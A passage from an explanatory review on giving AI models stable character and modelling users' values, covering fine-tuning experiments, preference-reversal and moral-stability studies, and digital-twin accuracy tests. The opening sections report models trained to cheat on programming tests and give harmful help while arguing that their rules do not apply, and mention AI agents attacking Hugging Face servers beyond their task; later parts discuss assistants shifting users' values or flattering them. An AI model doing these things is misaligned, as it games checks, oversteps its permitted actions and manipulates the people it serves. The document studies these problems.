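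Jagadeesh and colleagues had more success when they trained a model in beneficial traits and then trained it to give bad medical advice. Its health scores fell nearly as much as those of a comparison model, but it lost only 0.08 points on a general test of misalignment, while the comparison model lost 0.36. The comparison model had no earlier reinforcement learning, so the researchers accept that a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

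They also found that a stable character need not make an assistant less adaptable. Prompts for harmful behaviour affected the beneficial model less than a comparison model with equal training, but a prompt for careful medical advice improved both models by about the same amount. They did not test prompts that described a user's values.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI on a constitution with five rules. Three concerned harm, honesty and cheating on evaluations. The other two were preferences for certain cheeses and for America, which the original model lacked and the researchers could easily track. To put character and reward in direct conflict, they then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking one of the rules, either by helping with certain harmful requests or by cheating at programming.

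The constitution slowed the model's learning to give harmful help, but by the end it did so about as often as a model with no character training. It also learned to cheat at programming. Outside the behaviour that earned rewards, more of the character survived:

| Part of the character | After rewards for breaking a rule |
|---|---|
| Not cheating on written tasks unlike the programming ones | The model cheated about half as often as one without character training |
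| Not lying | Lying barely rose after rewards for harmful help |
| Preferring certain cheeses | Mostly survived |
| Preferring America | Often weakened |

When the character-trained model gave harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply in 92% of cases, compared with 34% for the model without character training. An adviser could fail in the same way, describing itself as caring about the woman's father while arguing that his situation doesn't really count as needing care.

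Li and colleagues found that models are less likely to reinterpret rules when the values behind those rules are explained. Khursheed and colleagues later compared models trained on constitutions with and without reasons and saw little difference. But the reasons they used were unusual, justifying even honesty and avoiding harm as good for America. They also trained only one model per constitution, so better reasons might still help.

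The experiments suggest that character lasts best when later training supports it or leaves it alone. Khursheed and colleagues also cite reports that the effects of anti-scheming training weakened only slightly during later training in other skills, and that the effects of constitutional documents persisted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness. But developers can accidentally reward bad behaviour, for example when a programming test has a loophole. Khursheed and colleagues suggest this could be one factor in recent incidents such as the attack by OpenAI agents on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

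### Characters for systems more capable than any person

Critics expect the problem to grow as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues partly agree. Networks that start with random weights have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman level without seeing a human game, so goal-directed behaviour can develop without a human-like character. A language model already has characters from pretraining to draw on, and adapting one is probably easier than developing new goals from nothing. But with enough further training, the model could learn strategies that none of those characters would explain. Marks and colleagues did not notice their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though this is only an impression.

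*Taking the Training Wheels Off* illustrates a further problem with Atticus Finch, the principled lawyer in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. A model can imitate him in situations a person might face, but there is no evidence of what he would do with abilities far beyond any human's, and no assurance that he would use them well. In the discussion of the essay, its author compares relying on Finch in this way to choosing the kindest of thirty pre-school children and trying to work out from that child's values how an adult should behave.

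Defenders reply that a model doesn't have to copy Finch's actions. It could extend his values and way of reasoning, including his willingness to correct his own mistakes. This would be more likely to work if good values share a structure that any sufficiently capable mind could recognise. Emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one kind of bad behaviour also shows others, could be evidence of such a structure. But the essay suggests that the pattern may only reflect human habits, since the sort of person who posts sabotaged code online is probably unpleasant in other ways too.

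It is hard to test which side is right, because almost every text that teaches a model useful skills also contains human values. Even a good textbook shows its author's wish to be helpful. The essay suggests pretraining a model on as much misaligned material as possible and measuring how far later training can improve it. The essay also says it would be impressive if a model trained on the values of *Beowulf* worked out for itself that animal welfare matters.

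This dispute matters less for personal advice. People have long had to choose between taking a job far away and staying near an ageing parent, and pretraining data contains many examples of friends and relatives advising them well. The critics' objection applies more to an agent that has to act in situations for which there are no human examples.

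## The case that there is no fixed set of values to capture

Even an adviser of good character has to find out what matters to the woman, which assumes that there is an answer to find. Sceptics doubt this for three reasons. Her preferences may partly come from how someone asks about them. There may be no common scale on which to rank her career and her father. And her values may change over time, perhaps because of the adviser.

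### Preferences that depend on the question

The classic evidence comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), in which Lichtenstein and Slovic gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

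Someone with a settled preference should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of the students (73%) priced the long shot higher every time they chose the safer bet. Random mistakes don't explain this. Choosing the safer bet but pricing the long shot higher made up 42.5% of responses, and the opposite contradiction only 3.1%. If people had one true preference and sometimes misreported it, the two contradictions would be equally common under the version of that explanation that best fits the data.

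The pattern also appeared among 14 students who played for real money and gave every answer three times. Six of them always reversed in this way and five sometimes did. In an interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released, one participant chose the safer bet all three times but priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

This is probably because people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds count for more. A value model fitted to this participant's choices would predict his other choices well, and one fitted to his prices would predict his other prices well. But the two models would rank the two bets differently, and more data of either kind wouldn't resolve the difference.

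The woman might answer in a similar way. If we ask her to choose between the job and staying, she may think mainly of her father. If we ask what salary would persuade her to move, she may start from the money. The experiments don't prove this, and the researchers designed the pairs of bets to produce reversals. The bets in each pair also had nearly equal average payoffs, so the experiments don't show that people would reverse a preference for something clearly better.

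### Asking the same moral question ten times

Answers can also change when the method stays the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another, all of whom completed at least half of the questions.

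When nearly everyone favoured the same patient, people departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time. In the four cases that divided participants most, they did so 10% to 14% of the time, though the paper's abstract gives the range as 10% to 18%. Two surveys of the same person would conflict more often than this, because someone who departs from their usual answer 14% of the time will give different answers on about 24% of pairs of occasions (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

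To look for a cause, the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices. The model estimated how much weight the person gave to features such as years of life gained, and the researchers used those weights to score each patient. In the divided cases, people's answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were close. Haste doesn't seem to be the reason, because people took longer when they departed from their usual choice.

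However, someone whose values never changed could produce the same pattern, because random errors are most common when the scores are close. In the Bradley-Terry model, a constant gap of 1.8 between two options' scores would lead the person to choose the lower-scoring option 14% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues therefore also looked for changes in the way each person decides. They trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients:

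| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same person | 80% to 81% |
| Two different people | 73% to 75% |
| Two sessions of a simulated person who follows a fixed rule without error | 88% to 89% |

People's measured agreement with themselves was only slightly higher than their agreement with strangers, but part of the shortfall could be noise, and we can't tell from the study how much. The same-person models used one session each, so they had much less data than the models of different people, which used all of each person's sessions. The simulated person also never made a random error. The samples were small and mostly American, and nobody's own treatment depended on the answers.

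The result complicates efforts to learn a person's values efficiently, because the close cases that reveal most about where she draws the line are also those where she is least likely to give the same answer twice. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns researchers to consider how much a person's answers are likely to vary before letting a system choose its own questions.

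### Values without a common scale

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) agrees that people construct their preferences, but argues that they do so from values and reasons. On this view, there may be plenty to learn about the woman, but her preferences are the wrong thing to model. They don't include her reasons for them, so they give little guidance about options she hasn't yet considered.

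Some options may not even have a ranking. The paper's example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. Someone might prefer neither and yet not consider them equal. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and a small improvement distinguishes it from a tie. Suppose the woman can't rank the job against staying, and the company adds 1% to the salary. If the options were tied, the extra money would settle the matter:

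*r*(job) = *r*(stay) and *r*(job + 1%) > *r*(job), so *r*(job + 1%) > *r*(stay)

Suppose a person can't decide between two options, and one of them then becomes slightly better. If she is just as undecided as before, no single score for each option can represent her view, because any improvement would break a tie between two scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences of this kind in real people.

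A reward model that multiplies her weights by shared base functions will rank the options anyway, because it assumes a fixed exchange rate between career and family. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling three stages, in which the person evaluates each option by separate values, weighs those values against each other where she can, and then decides. The model can leave some options unranked after the second stage. One way to do this is to give each option a range of scores, such as 1.0 to 2.0 for the job and 0.8 to 1.9 for staying, and to rank two options only if their ranges don't overlap.

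The philosopher Ruth Chang has a related account of hard choices, in which the options are "on a par" and the person makes one of them worth choosing by committing to it. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) applies this account to personalised advisers. If the woman's choice is hard in Chang's sense, even a perfect record of her life up to the day she decides would not contain the answer.

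Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI should follow norms that fit its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those norms. They accept preference scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. A general assistant should instead meet the standard of a good assistant, which must cover users whose preferences are incomplete or conflict over time. Such a standard might require the assistant to tell the woman that her values don't settle the question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system could not do this because they had instructed it to take a clear side.

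Role norms would govern how an assistant uses its model of the woman's values, but they don't remove the need for that model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person it is meant to help.

### The Anchoring Problem

Suppose the assistant recorded two years ago that the woman wanted to be someone who puts her family first. When it reminds her of this, she replies that it doesn't describe her. Lang imagines an adviser with two models of its user, one of the person she is now and one of the person she aspires to be, whose advice tries to narrow the gap between them. He gives three possible explanations for a reply like hers:

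- The record was never accurate.
- Her values have changed.
- The record is still accurate, but she is disowning it because it is hard to live up to.

"I never thought that" suggests that the record is inaccurate, and "I no longer think that" suggests that the person's view has changed, but someone making excuses could say either.

Lang calls the resulting dilemma the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "drop anchor" by keeping to the values the user started with, but this may hold her to values she has good reason to give up. If it instead "chases the horizon" by accepting whatever she says now, it will accept every excuse, along with any drift that its own advice has caused.

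His solution is for the adviser and the user to reason together. The adviser asks for more justification when a change is sudden, large and poorly explained than when it is small and has an obvious cause. By default it supports the values the user endorses on reflection. But it has to allow for cases where an impulse that conflicts with someone's stated values may be the beginning of better ones, as when Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong.

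The proposal, which Lang doesn't test, gives the original record an advantage it may not deserve. If the woman first described her values just after a bad night at the hospital, the adviser would demand that she justify abandoning an answer that owed much to its timing. People who argue well would also find it easier to get their changes accepted. And the adviser needs some theory of what counts as a real change of values. Lang thinks this theory can't itself be personalised, so part of the developer's philosophy will always be built in.

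### When the adviser changes the values it serves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. Reinforcement learning usually assumes one fixed reward function. They use a family of them, *R*_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action *a* by the AI can change both the outside situation *s* and the person:

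(*s*ₜ, θₜ) → *a*ₜ → (*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁)

The same event can now receive different scores, depending on which version of the person evaluates it.

In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system uses his rating at each moment, showing him three conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Inaction scores zero, so the best policy is to convert him. Training the system to maximise his ratings is enough to produce this policy, even if nobody designs it to persuade anyone.

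Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose user can change, and find a flaw in each:

| Whose judgement the AI tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she approves of it afterwards |
| The person at the start | The AI may lock in her old values, or make her later self miserable |
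| The person she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her do better than that, and may still influence her |
| The person at each moment, with no influence on her development allowed | There may be very little the AI can do |
| The person at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Some harmful influence, such as clickbait, pays off immediately |
| One version of her that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
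| Every version of her she could become | Often only inaction is acceptable to all of them |

Dropping anchor corresponds roughly to satisfying the person as she was at the start, and chasing the horizon to satisfying her as she is at each moment. The formal version shows that dropping anchor may not preserve the original values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition will encourage him to write, and so turn him into someone who rejects that ambition.

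Carroll and colleagues think current training methods come close to some of these objectives. Training recommender systems on clicks resembles the first row of the table. Training chatbots on human ratings resembles the second, because people rate a reply after reading it, so flattery can raise the rating. Value models that update themselves can also influence the values they learn. Branwen's proposed twin, for example, would train on everything its owner writes, including what she writes after months of its advice, so it could end up recording its own influence as her values.

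The last row of the table describes an objective that Carroll and colleagues propose themselves. It allows a policy π only if every version of the person expects to do at least as well under it as under inaction, π₀:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

Arranging reliable transport to her father's hospital appointments would probably pass this test, since the woman would welcome it whether career or family came first, but urging her to take the job would not. The rule therefore suits practical help better than advice on the decision. To apply it, a developer would also need to know who she might become and what would have happened without the AI. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but the paper doesn't measure how often real advisers change their users' values.

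### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of value models reply that broad values are more stable than single choices. This is partly because random errors tend to cancel when researchers average several answers. If one rating correlates 0.5 with itself a month later, the average of three similar ratings with independent errors should correlate 0.75 with itself (3 × 0.5 / (1 + 2 × 0.5)). The retests that Park and colleagues used to benchmark their twins fit this pattern. Over two weeks, personality scores built from many questions were more stable than answers to single survey questions, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable.

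Two weeks is too short to tell us much about values, and personality traits are not values. The reliability figures for Schwartz's questionnaire don't show whether values are stable either, because Cronbach's alpha compares answers from a single sitting. We would need to know how well each of the 19 scores predicts the same person's score several weeks and several years later. Even very steady scores would leave the hardest part unresolved, because the woman's profile could stay the same for a decade and her choice between the job and her father could still be close.

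Another reply is that a value model can include its own uncertainty, as VRF does with its distributions over a person's weights. This works if the uncertainty comes from having too little data. But a model that gives the woman a 60% chance of taking the job doesn't say why it is unsure, and the right response depends on the reason:

| Why her answers vary | How an adviser could tell |
|---|---|
| Random error | Her answers scatter around the same preference, however it asks |
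| Indifference | A slightly higher salary settles the choice |
| No common scale | A slightly higher salary leaves her as undecided as before |
| A preference made by the question | Her answers are steady within each way of asking but differ between them |
| A change in her values | Her answers shift under every way of asking and don't shift back |

Asking more questions of the same kind will reduce the uncertainty only if it comes from random error. If she is indifferent, the assistant can reasonably choose for her, provided that the choice affects nobody else. Boerstler and colleagues add this condition because the kidney patients and the woman's father are not indifferent.

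The adviser could also ask people to resolve their contradictions and endorse any changes. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried something like this with 11 of the students who had played for money. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after the interviewer showed how someone could exploit them by selling them the long shot, swapping it for the safer bet and buying that back for less. At prices of 550 and 400 points, the student would lose 150 points each round. The remaining two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

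Most people can settle on one answer once they see the conflict. But the interviewer was pressing them to be consistent, so the interview may have shaped their final answers as much as the questions shaped their first ones. Asking people to endorse a change after it has happened is an even weaker safeguard, since Bob would happily endorse becoming a conspiracy theorist. Asking beforehand as well would help. The woman could say now that she would welcome feeling less guilty about her father but not caring less about him, and the adviser could check later changes against that statement.

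### A study that could measure the stability

To find out how stable people's values are, researchers would need to follow the same people for years. They could measure the values of several hundred people by questionnaire, by the choices they make, and by asking what they would give up to get one option over another. They would repeat these measurements after a few weeks and then every year. A random half of the participants would use an assistant that keeps and updates a value profile, and the other half would not. The repeat after a few weeks would show how much random error there is, and differences between the methods would show how much answers depend on the way the question is asked. If the two groups' values diverged, the assistant would be the likely cause.

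The most useful comparison would be between old and new profiles. If a participant's first-year profile predicts a hard decision in the third year nearly as well as a new one does, and much better than the profile of someone similar, then she has values stable enough to capture. If only the new profile works, a value model must be renewed regularly, and the half without an assistant would show how much of the change would have happened anyway. If neither profile predicts hard decisions better than a stranger's does, the sceptics are right about hard decisions, which are the ones people most want advice on.

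## How well value models predict what people judge and choose

Researchers have tested many value models on survey answers, experiments and stated intentions to find out how closely they match people now. The reported results range from 85% accuracy to a correlation of 0.20, partly because the studies measured different things.

### How a good score can hide a bad model

Suppose four people rate from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to move away for work, and three models predict their ratings. All the numbers here are invented.

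| | Real answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman's brother | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Her friend | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| The woman | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Her neighbour | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Group average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Average error | | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy | | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Correlation with real answers | | none | 0 | 0.99 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error divided by 6, the range of the scale. Models A and B both match the group average exactly, and B also matches the spread of the answers. A company that only wanted to know how willing people are to move on average could use either. But neither can identify who is more willing, because A predicts the same answer for everyone and B assigns people each other's answers.

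Model C's predictions are too high for all four people, but the spacing between them is almost exactly right. Subtracting 1.5 from each prediction raises C's accuracy to 0.92. Without that correction, C is no more accurate than A, although only C has learned anything about the woman.

Correlations can mislead too, because there are two ways to calculate them. One compares different people's answers to the same question, which shows how well the model predicts, for example, who is more willing to move. The other uses one person's answers to many questions and shows how well the model predicts what she agrees with most. A high correlation of this second kind is easier to get without information about her. Most people rank caring for those close to them well above having power over others, so a model that predicted this typical ranking for everyone would correlate well with most individuals'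 answers.

### Five hundred questions about each person

The largest public test of digital twins began with *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset from Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025). They surveyed 2,058 Americans in four rounds, which took each person about two and a half hours in total. The first three rounds contained 500 questions on personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and risk, and demographics, along with 16 well-known experiments on judgement and decisions about whether to buy products at given prices.

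The researchers withheld each person's answers to the 88 questions from the experiments and purchases, and put the person's other answers into a language model's prompt. The model then predicted the withheld answers. The participants answered the same 88 questions again in the fourth round, two to four weeks after first answering them.

The twins scored 71.7%, on the same measure of accuracy as in the invented example. The participants' own second answers scored 81.7% against their first. Dividing one by the other gives 88%, which sounds close to the limit. However, random guessing scored 59.2%, because a guess is rarely at the opposite end of the scale from the real answer. Measured from that starting point, the twins covered a little over half of the distance to the human retest:

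(71.7 − 59.2) / (81.7 − 59.2) = 0.56

Some of the twins' errors were large and all in one direction. One question described a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the right number, so the experiment's misleading hint had no effect on them. About 45% of the participants supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them. The twins could score well on average and still be wrong on questions like these for nearly half the people they represented.

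### The mega-study

The dataset did not show how much the 500 questions had helped, since the researchers did not compare the twins with a model that knew only a person's demographics. The withheld experiments were also so well known that language models could have been trained on descriptions of them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. Before collecting the data, the researchers registered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or the likelihood of applying for a particular job.

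They compared twins that had a person's whole record with versions of the same model, GPT-4.1, that had less information:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record of about 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

(The model that knew nothing about anyone has a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

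Using the full record instead of demographics alone raised accuracy by 0.002, a difference that chance could easily produce. The correlation rose more clearly, from 0.145 to 0.197, but remained weak. If the answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.197 means the twins would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with about 55% using demographics alone and 50% by tossing a coin.

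Some results were better than the averages. In a study that asked people how much they felt a lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. As with Model C, the twins could predict who felt it more strongly, but not how strongly each person felt it.

Correlations were also higher for questions about personality, conflict and helping others than for questions about politics or those where one answer makes the respondent look good. The twins seemed more inclined than people to give the flattering answer. The job-and-parent case has features of both kinds of question. It concerns an obligation to another person, but few people find it easy to admit that they would rather leave, so a twin might give the more respectable answer, that the woman would stay.

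### Why the twins resemble one another

Peng and colleagues found that one cause of the low scores is that the twins stay too close to the language model's default. The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer differed from its own person's by 25% of the scale, but from that of a model with no personal information by only 17.5%, and from that of a model with demographic information by 13%. The twin of a 50-year-old woman with a degree therefore tends to answer more like a typical woman of that age and education than like the woman herself.

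If researchers had real answers from a sample of people, they could correct some of this by shifting and stretching the twins' answers until the average and the spread were right, as subtracting 1.5 did for Model C. But this leaves the order of the people unchanged, so it would not raise a correlation of 0.20.

The twins' answers also differed from the participants' in consistent directions. They showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm. DAPLab, a Columbia University research group that includes several of the same researchers, reports that richer descriptions of a person can make the simulated answers more progressive, so adding detail to a profile doesn't necessarily bring the model's answers closer to the person's.

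The twins were also too rational. They answered factual questions with near-perfect knowledge and did not show some common biases in choosing between products. They showed a strong "default effect", the tendency to stick with whatever option is already selected, in a famous experiment but not in a new one testing the same effect. This suggests that the twins reproduced the famous result because the model's training data described it, which is a reason to distrust tests that use well-known experiments.

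Such errors don't affect everyone equally. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. People with unusual commitments may therefore get the least accurate models of their values, even though they have the most to gain from an adviser that knows those values.

### How much of the shortfall is noise

People's answers vary from one occasion to the next, so no model could reach a correlation of 1. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which also analyses the Twin-2K-500 data, notes that its own correlations between twins and people depend on both the quality of the model and how predictable the people are.

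If people's answers correlate with their own later answers at a level *c*, and the errors on the two occasions are independent, the highest correlation any model could expect to reach is the square root of *c*. Even if *c* were only 0.5 in the mega-study, a perfect model of each person would reach about 0.71, far above 0.20, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the result.

The mega-study gives little sign that a better language model would help. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several versions of Gemini up to Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 they had fine-tuned on the dataset. The original GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off did best, with a correlation of 0.232. They did not test models released since. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* also warns against treating its correlations as the limit for every possible twin.

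The record itself may limit the twins' accuracy. It consists mostly of ratings and test answers, whereas Park and colleagues' twins, which had higher reported scores, drew on interviews about people's lives. But the tests also differed. According to Peng and colleagues, the interview study calculated its correlations within each person, across questions, which makes a high score easier to reach. To separate these explanations, researchers could interview some Twin-2K-500 participants, build one twin from each person's interview and another from their existing record, and test both on the same new questions.

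One result of the mega-study supports using short written profiles. The twins did about as well when the researchers replaced the full record of about 128,000 characters with a summary a tenth as long. The summary gave results such as a personality score with its percentile, but left out the individual questions behind it.

### Forecasting a person or playing one

The wording of the request also affects how well a model predicts. A developer can tell a model who the user is, tell it to answer as that person, or ask it to predict what that person would say. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether these requests are interchangeable. They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international study of beliefs, and 13 combinations of language and country, such as Spanish in Mexico and Arabic in Egypt.

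Each model answered every question in four ways: in the local language with no mention of a country, after the user said "I am from" the country, as if the model were from there, and as a prediction of how someone from there would answer. The researchers measured how far each answer was from the real distribution of answers in that country, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared this distance with that of the model's ordinary answer in English:

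alignment = distance of the ordinary English answer − distance of the new answer

A positive result means that the request brought the model closer to the people in question.

| Model | Local language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How would someone from… answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
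| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

For three of the four models, asking for a forecast worked best. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did better with a forecast than with role-play in all 13 combinations, and Qwen did so in 11. For Claude, the choice made almost no difference. Gemini's result is less reliable than the others because the model gave usable answers to only 79% of the forecasting questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

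Even the best request removed only about a fifth of the original distance, which fell from 0.343 to 0.270 for GPT-5.4. Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable because the researchers compared the model's single answer with the range of answers from a whole population. If 62% of people in a country say yes and 38% say no, the best single answer is still 0.38 away.

The low scores for "I am from…" aren't necessarily failures. A user who writes that isn't asking the model to adopt the typical opinions of their country, and many users would object if it did. The woman may want advice that takes her culture into account without assuming that she thinks like most people from her country.

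The models did best where a country differs from the English-speaking world in well-known ways. The largest gains were on religion, with smaller gains on topics such as work and the roles of men and women. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions were much harder. For Britain, Canada and the United States, forecasting helped GPT-5.4 only slightly and made Qwen worse. About 40% of Qwen's answers moved further from the human ones, and only about a quarter moved closer.

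These results are about groups, so a high score would not show that a model can predict any one person. They suggest an easy experiment. Someone who builds a twin from the woman's record could ask the model "How would this woman answer?", separately tell it to be her, and compare both sets of responses with answers she has already given. If the pattern for countries applies to individuals, asking for a forecast should work better than role-play where she differs from other people in familiar ways, but help little where she differs from her brother.

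### A month of conversation with a chatbot

A value model may also have to work from whatever the person happens to mention. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people in their twenties to chat for about a month with "Day", a companion built on Claude Sonnet 4. Day had instructions to behave like a curious friend, with no mention of values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each, about work, food, games and worries. Each then spent up to two hours examining what an AI had inferred from these conversations.

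The researchers divided the examination into three parts. For extraction, participants explored a map of topics drawn from their chats, with the evidence for each. For embodiment, they read answers that four AI personas had written on their behalf to five questions, and rated how much each one was like them. Two of the questions were about wealth and community, and the participants had written the other three as questions they might ask a potential friend. For explanation, an AI filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire as each participant and gave its reasons, and the participant compared the results with their own.

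The persona ratings are the most useful for comparing methods, because participants didn't know which persona was which. In the table, 0% means "not like me at all" and 100% means "very much like me".

| What the persona was built from | All questions | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|
| A month of chats | 77% | 77% |
| The participant's 19 value scores | 73% | 72% |
| Random value scores | 51% | 54% |
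| The reverse of the participant's views | 35% | 25% |

With 20 participants, the difference between the first two rows is too small to support a firm conclusion. People recognised answers based on a profile of 19 numbers, taken from a questionnaire that takes a few minutes, almost as readily as answers based on a month of chat messages. Some found the questionnaire-based answers generic, though, and preferred the details in the chat-based ones, such as a love of national parks or a fear of heights.

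Participants rated personas built from their own values more than 20 points higher than the random persona, so they can tell their own values from arbitrary ones, at least when both appear as answers to concrete questions. This is some evidence against the worry that people will approve of any written profile that sounds pleasant. Participants still rated the random persona around the middle of the scale, and some said its answers were general enough to fit anyone. It is less clear how much they were judging values and how much tone, because the rating combined the two. Some participants said they agreed with an answer but would never put it that way.

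On the questionnaire, the AI's score for a value matched the participant's exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Random guessing on a six-point scale would match 17% of the time and come within one point no more than half the time. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of about 0.58. This correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how closely a typical person's profile would have correlated with the participants' scores, since people rank the 19 values in broadly similar ways. The AI tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition.

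By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues distinguish such impressions from actual alignment. In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 chose the chart of their own questionnaire answers over the AI's chart as the better representation of their values.

People can believe an AI's account of their values even when it is inaccurate. In one exchange, a participant had given 5 out of 6 to the statement that his country's security matters to him. The AI gave it 2, explaining that he didn't really think about it. The subject had never come up in the chats, but he seemed to accept the explanation when he read it. If the woman never mentions her father to an assistant because she finds the subject painful, the assistant could conclude that he matters little to her, and explain this convincingly enough to make her doubt herself.

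When a model and a person's questionnaire disagree, either can be wrong. One participant preferred the AI's chart after realising that she had misread some of the questions, and another said that Koreans like her tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale.

### What a text says about someone's values

Inferring values from text is difficult partly because the same words can express different values. In one of Yun and colleagues' examples, the AI inferred the values of security and power over resources from messages such as "im sick of taxes" and "i work so hard". Another reader might take "i work so hard" as a sign that the person values achievement, or is just tired. Researchers need to know whether people would agree on the right reading before they conclude that a model got it wrong.

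Simple percentages exaggerate such agreement, because most messages express few of the 19 values and readers will often agree that a value is absent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two readers each mark tradition as present in 10% of the woman's messages. They would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree on 86%, κ is 0.04/0.18, or about 0.22, which is weak. Even a model that had learned one reader's labels perfectly would then look inaccurate when judged against the other's.

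Yun and colleagues compared the AI's scores with the participants' own, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The highest values were 0.48 for humility and 0.41 for achievement. These figures don't show whether the AI read the chats poorly or the chats contained too little evidence. If several people had read the same chats and answered the questionnaire as they thought the participant would, their agreement with one another would have shown how much the chats reveal, and their agreement with the participant would have been a fair benchmark for the AI.

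### A test on real decisions

Methods for building value models don't yet have a common test. The gains reported for written profiles, reward models and digital twins were measured on different people and questions, and from different starting points, so we can't use them to tell which method is best.

Nearly all of the outcomes are also answers on a screen. Saying that you would probably apply for a job is much quicker and less consequential than applying. The main exception is Park and colleagues' set of economic games, which people played for real money.

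A better test would use real decisions that matter to the people making them and that are not in any model's data. Researchers could recruit people who expect to make such a decision within a few months, such as whether to accept a job, move house or take in a relative. Each person would complete a questionnaire, make a set of choices between options, and give an interview. The researchers would use these responses to build a written profile, a reward model and a digital twin of each person, all with the same language model. Before the person decides, they would use each of the three to predict the probability of every option.

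They would need several comparisons to interpret the results:

- The same language model with no personal information would show how predictable the decision is from the facts alone.
- The model with only demographic information would show what the person's values add to that.
- A profile belonging to someone similar would show whether the details are really individual.
- A close friend's prediction would show how well someone who knows the person can do.

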